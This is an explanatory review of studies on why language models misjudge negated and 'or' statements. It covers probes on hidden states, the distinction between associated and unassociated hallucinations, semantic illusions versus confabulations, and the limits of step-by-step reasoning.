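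Most of Mistral-7B's errors on negated text came from a bias toward calling nearly all of it hallucinated. The model correctly flagged 578 of the 600 negated texts that contained a hallucination, but accepted only 39 of the 600 that did not. This bias could arise if the model lacked a truth signal, since it would still have to give an answer. It could also arise from a habit of associating "not" with error, even if the hidden states separated the two groups well.

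The bias against accepting true statements also appears in statements without negation. Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, gave GPT-5.2 statements about syntax from research articles and false versions of them. The model rejected 89% of the false statements made with a simple negation and 92% of those that contradicted the original in other ways. It also rejected about 48% of the true statements, which Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute more to caution than to lack of knowledge. The negated statements were all false, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5.2 accepts true negated statements.

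Some tests require no factual knowledge. *On the logical skills of large language models* (2025) gave models problems about set membership, with one negation and a varying number of conditions joined by "and". Mistral Large from November 2024 scored between 49% and 51% on yes-or-no questions, regardless of the number of conditions. If combining many results were the difficulty, the score should have fallen as conditions were added.

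### Knowing more than the answer shows

The proposed explanation predicts that when a model gives a wrong answer, its hidden states should contain little information about the right one. In 2023, Liu, Casper and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the answers of two early models with linear probes on their hidden states. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the accuracies in percent were:

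| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, general yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, science questions with two options | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, true and false assertions | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On CREAK, the model's answers were no better than guessing, while the probe was right 71% of the time. This resembles Llama-3.1-8B's results with "or", where a probe may find information that is missing from the answers.

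But when Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by confidence, they found that the probe or the model's answer was uncertain in most of them. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were rare except in CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On SciQ, the probe and the answers did well on partly different questions, which is why combining them helped. Probes also have an unfair advantage, because they learn from labelled examples while the model answers without any. When the researchers trained the smaller model, GPT2-XL, on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK.

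In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect wrong answers that models had written freely. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. The signal was concentrated at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, a probe at those words had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply.

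They then had the model write 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including ones where the model usually wrote a wrong answer but occasionally wrote the right one. For those questions, the hidden states contained information that could have prevented the error, so a weak truth signal is a poor explanation for it.

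The signal was less general than these figures suggest. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than a simple measure of the probability the model assigned to its own answer words. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. If combining statements logically is a separate skill, a detector trained on factual recall could miss logical errors even when the model represents them.

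*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning about cause and effect. When the evidence in a prompt contradicts common sense, the model's hidden states still match the answer the evidence supports, but its "yes" or "no" is weak or misleading. Shifting the hidden states along the direction that reveals the right answer does not reliably change the reply, so a signal can be readable without controlling what the model says.

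### Is the signal about truth or about recall?

Some hallucinations may produce hidden states that look just like those of correct answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. For example, a model that has learned Barack Obama's strong connection with Chicago can use it to complete a sentence about where he studied or worked, but also to wrongly claim that he was born there.

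They tested this on 12,293 factual prompts built from Wikidata. After collecting each answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A wrong answer counted as an "associated hallucination" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Llama-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

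| Test | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a last-token probe, Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUROC of a last-token probe, Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Refusals after training Llama to refuse that type | 33% | 82% |

The probes easily detected answers that had little to do with the subject, but they were poor at telling associated hallucinations from correct answers. Associated hallucinations made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. People often ask about popular subjects, so these errors may matter more in practice than their total suggests.

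The sorting method accounts for some of the contrast. It selects wrong answers that depend on the subject at least as much as correct answers do, which makes the two harder to tell apart using any signal linked to that dependence. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention and point to other measurements where associated hallucinations and correct answers also overlapped, including the similarity of hidden states at the last token. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the hidden states carry some information about these errors.

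A signal based only on recall would do badly on statements with logical words. Like t_P, it would rate a statement and its negation alike, because both draw on the same association. But in several models, t_G separates true from false in the same direction for affirmative and negated statements, which recall alone cannot do. Either those models compute something beyond recall when they read a finished statement, or a different signal is available when they write an answer.

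Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found evidence for two such signals in written answers. They trained probes on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question. This changed some of the probes' predictions but not others. The unaffected predictions also barely changed when the researchers deleted the question and showed the model only its answer. The probes depended on the question more often for popular subjects and for questions the model tended to get right, and relied on the answer alone more often for obscure subjects.

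That second signal can't reflect a logical word in the question. "Madrid" is right for "What is the capital of Spain?" and wrong for "What is not the capital of Spain?", but a detector that doesn't use the question has to score both answers the same. So hallucination detectors may be least reliable when a question is about an obscure subject and also contains "not", though Luo and colleagues did not test this combination.

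### Reading a claim is different from writing one

The experiments on logical form probe models at the full stop or at the end of a prompt, after they have read the complete statement. A model that is writing has to choose its words before the statement is complete, so a truth signal that forms at the full stop comes too late to prevent an error in that sentence. It could still affect what the model writes next, for instance by prompting a correction.

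In the experiments by Orgad and colleagues, a probe at the end of a TriviaQA question, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.77. They interpret this as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. It does not identify which particular sentence would be false.

When a model writes claims instead of judging them, the connective more prone to error also changes, from "or" to "and". Suppose a model gets each clause wrong 10% of the time, independently. A conjunction is false if either clause is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. A disjunction is false only if both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. A model that has written "Paris is in Spain or in" can still make the sentence true by adding "France", but a conjunction that already contains a false clause will be false whatever the model adds.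 So a model could be poor at judging "or" statements and still write very few false ones. The weakness would show up mainly when it checks claims someone else has written.

Even then, the typical error may not be accepting falsehoods, since a model that treats "or" like "and" rejects true "or" statements instead. That is a serious fault in a fact-checker, but not the kind of error the proposed explanation was meant to account for.

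To establish a causal link, researchers would have to change the truth signal of an "or" statement and see whether the model's answer changed too. No published study appears to have done this. Yu and colleagues changed answers to simple statements, and *France or Spain or Germany or France* intervened on disjunctions, but only to find out which part of the context each alternative belonged to. The result would also call for caution, because Ying and colleagues found that pushing hidden states along truth directions had a larger effect on questions the model was already confident about. If the same holds for "or" statements, an intervention could work well on the easy ones and have little effect on those the model gets wrong.

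### Missing facts, guesses and misread questions

A model may answer a complex question wrongly for reasons unrelated to logic. It may not know one of the facts. It may also guess, which training can encourage, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer rewards guessing. Or it may know the facts but respond to the question's wording rather than its meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) by asking each question many times.

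They used general-knowledge questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, they rephrased the question, varied the instructions and changed the randomness of the output. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychological experiment in which people answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. If no version produced the right answer and the model never expressed uncertainty, the error was a confabulation. These are the shares of all wrong answers, using ten rephrasings:

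| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One version allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", they expressed uncertainty in most cases where they had confabulated before. Many of their confident errors are therefore guesses they make when instructed to answer. This fits the idea that training rewards guessing, although the study did not vary the training.

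The 62% share of semantic illusions suggests that models often have the relevant fact but fail to use it. Existing methods for correcting hallucinations also worked much better on semantic illusions. Methods based on uncertainty estimates fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. However, a question counted as a semantic illusion if the model gave even one correct reply, and the typical question got a correct reply in only 13% to 17% of 30 rephrasings. Some of those replies could have been lucky guesses, so the 62% figure may overstate how often the model had the fact.

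None of these questions was chosen for its logical form, so all three causes operate without "not" or "or". They also apply to complex claims, which contain more facts the model may lack and more words it may misread. A study that blames a weak truth signal would first have to show that the model can judge each clause correctly by itself. Long and colleagues' affirmative scores provide rough evidence of this for "or", since Llama-3.1-8B judged about 97% of single clauses correctly. Yoon and colleagues addressed this for negation by counting only questions whose original versions the model had answered correctly.

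### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the problem?

A model that writes out its reasoning can judge an "or" statement one clause at a time. It can write down whether "carne" means "meat", do the same for the clause about "seven", and then combine the two answers, which are now part of the text. The truth signal is strongest for single clauses, so even Llama-3.1-8B should do almost as well on "or" statements as on single clauses if it combines the answers correctly.

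Older and smaller models do not always manage that last step. Asher and Bhar gave Llama-2-7B the premise "A young girl rides her bike" and the hypothesis "This little girl is riding her bike". The model correctly wrote that the hypothesis could not be false if the premise was true. Under the instructions, this meant "entailment", but the model concluded that the relation was neutral.

Seo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step prompts on negated text. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were about 51% accurate whether or not they explained their reasoning, while Qwen3-4B improved from 42% to 53% when it did. Half of these texts contained a hallucination, so even 53% is close to guessing. All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

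Asher and Bhar also argue on theoretical grounds that reasoning cannot be a complete solution. Each further step multiplies the probability of the whole chain by a number below 1, so they conclude that a long enough chain will eventually contain a logical error. The premise is correct, but a chain can become improbable just because there are many good ways to word each step. Whether a chain is sound depends on how often the model gets a step wrong and whether it corrects the mistake. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and no corrections, a chain of 1,000 steps would be sound only 37% of the time, but a chain of 10 steps would be sound 99% of the time, and a two-clause disjunction needs only about three.

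More recent tests still find that wording affects logical judgements. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If "A and B" is probable, then A and B are each probable, but the models' accuracy differed by about 5 points on average depending on whether the question asked about A or B. The difference was no more than 10 points for 25 of the 29 models. This effect is modest compared with the 42-point gap between "and" and "or" in Qwen2.5-7B, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

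The correct answer for an "or" statement can also depend on whether it is judged by formal logic or by everyday usage. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on inferences that include disjunctions, and separately analyses the cases where formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. In those cases, longer reasoning might move a model's answer towards either standard, but only a move towards formal logic would improve its score on datasets that label "or" by its truth table.

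Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. In the study by Kim and colleagues, only methods that brought in outside information corrected a substantial share of confabulations, and they corrected only about 20%. A model that checks "A or B" one clause at a time would still fail if it were confidently wrong about A.
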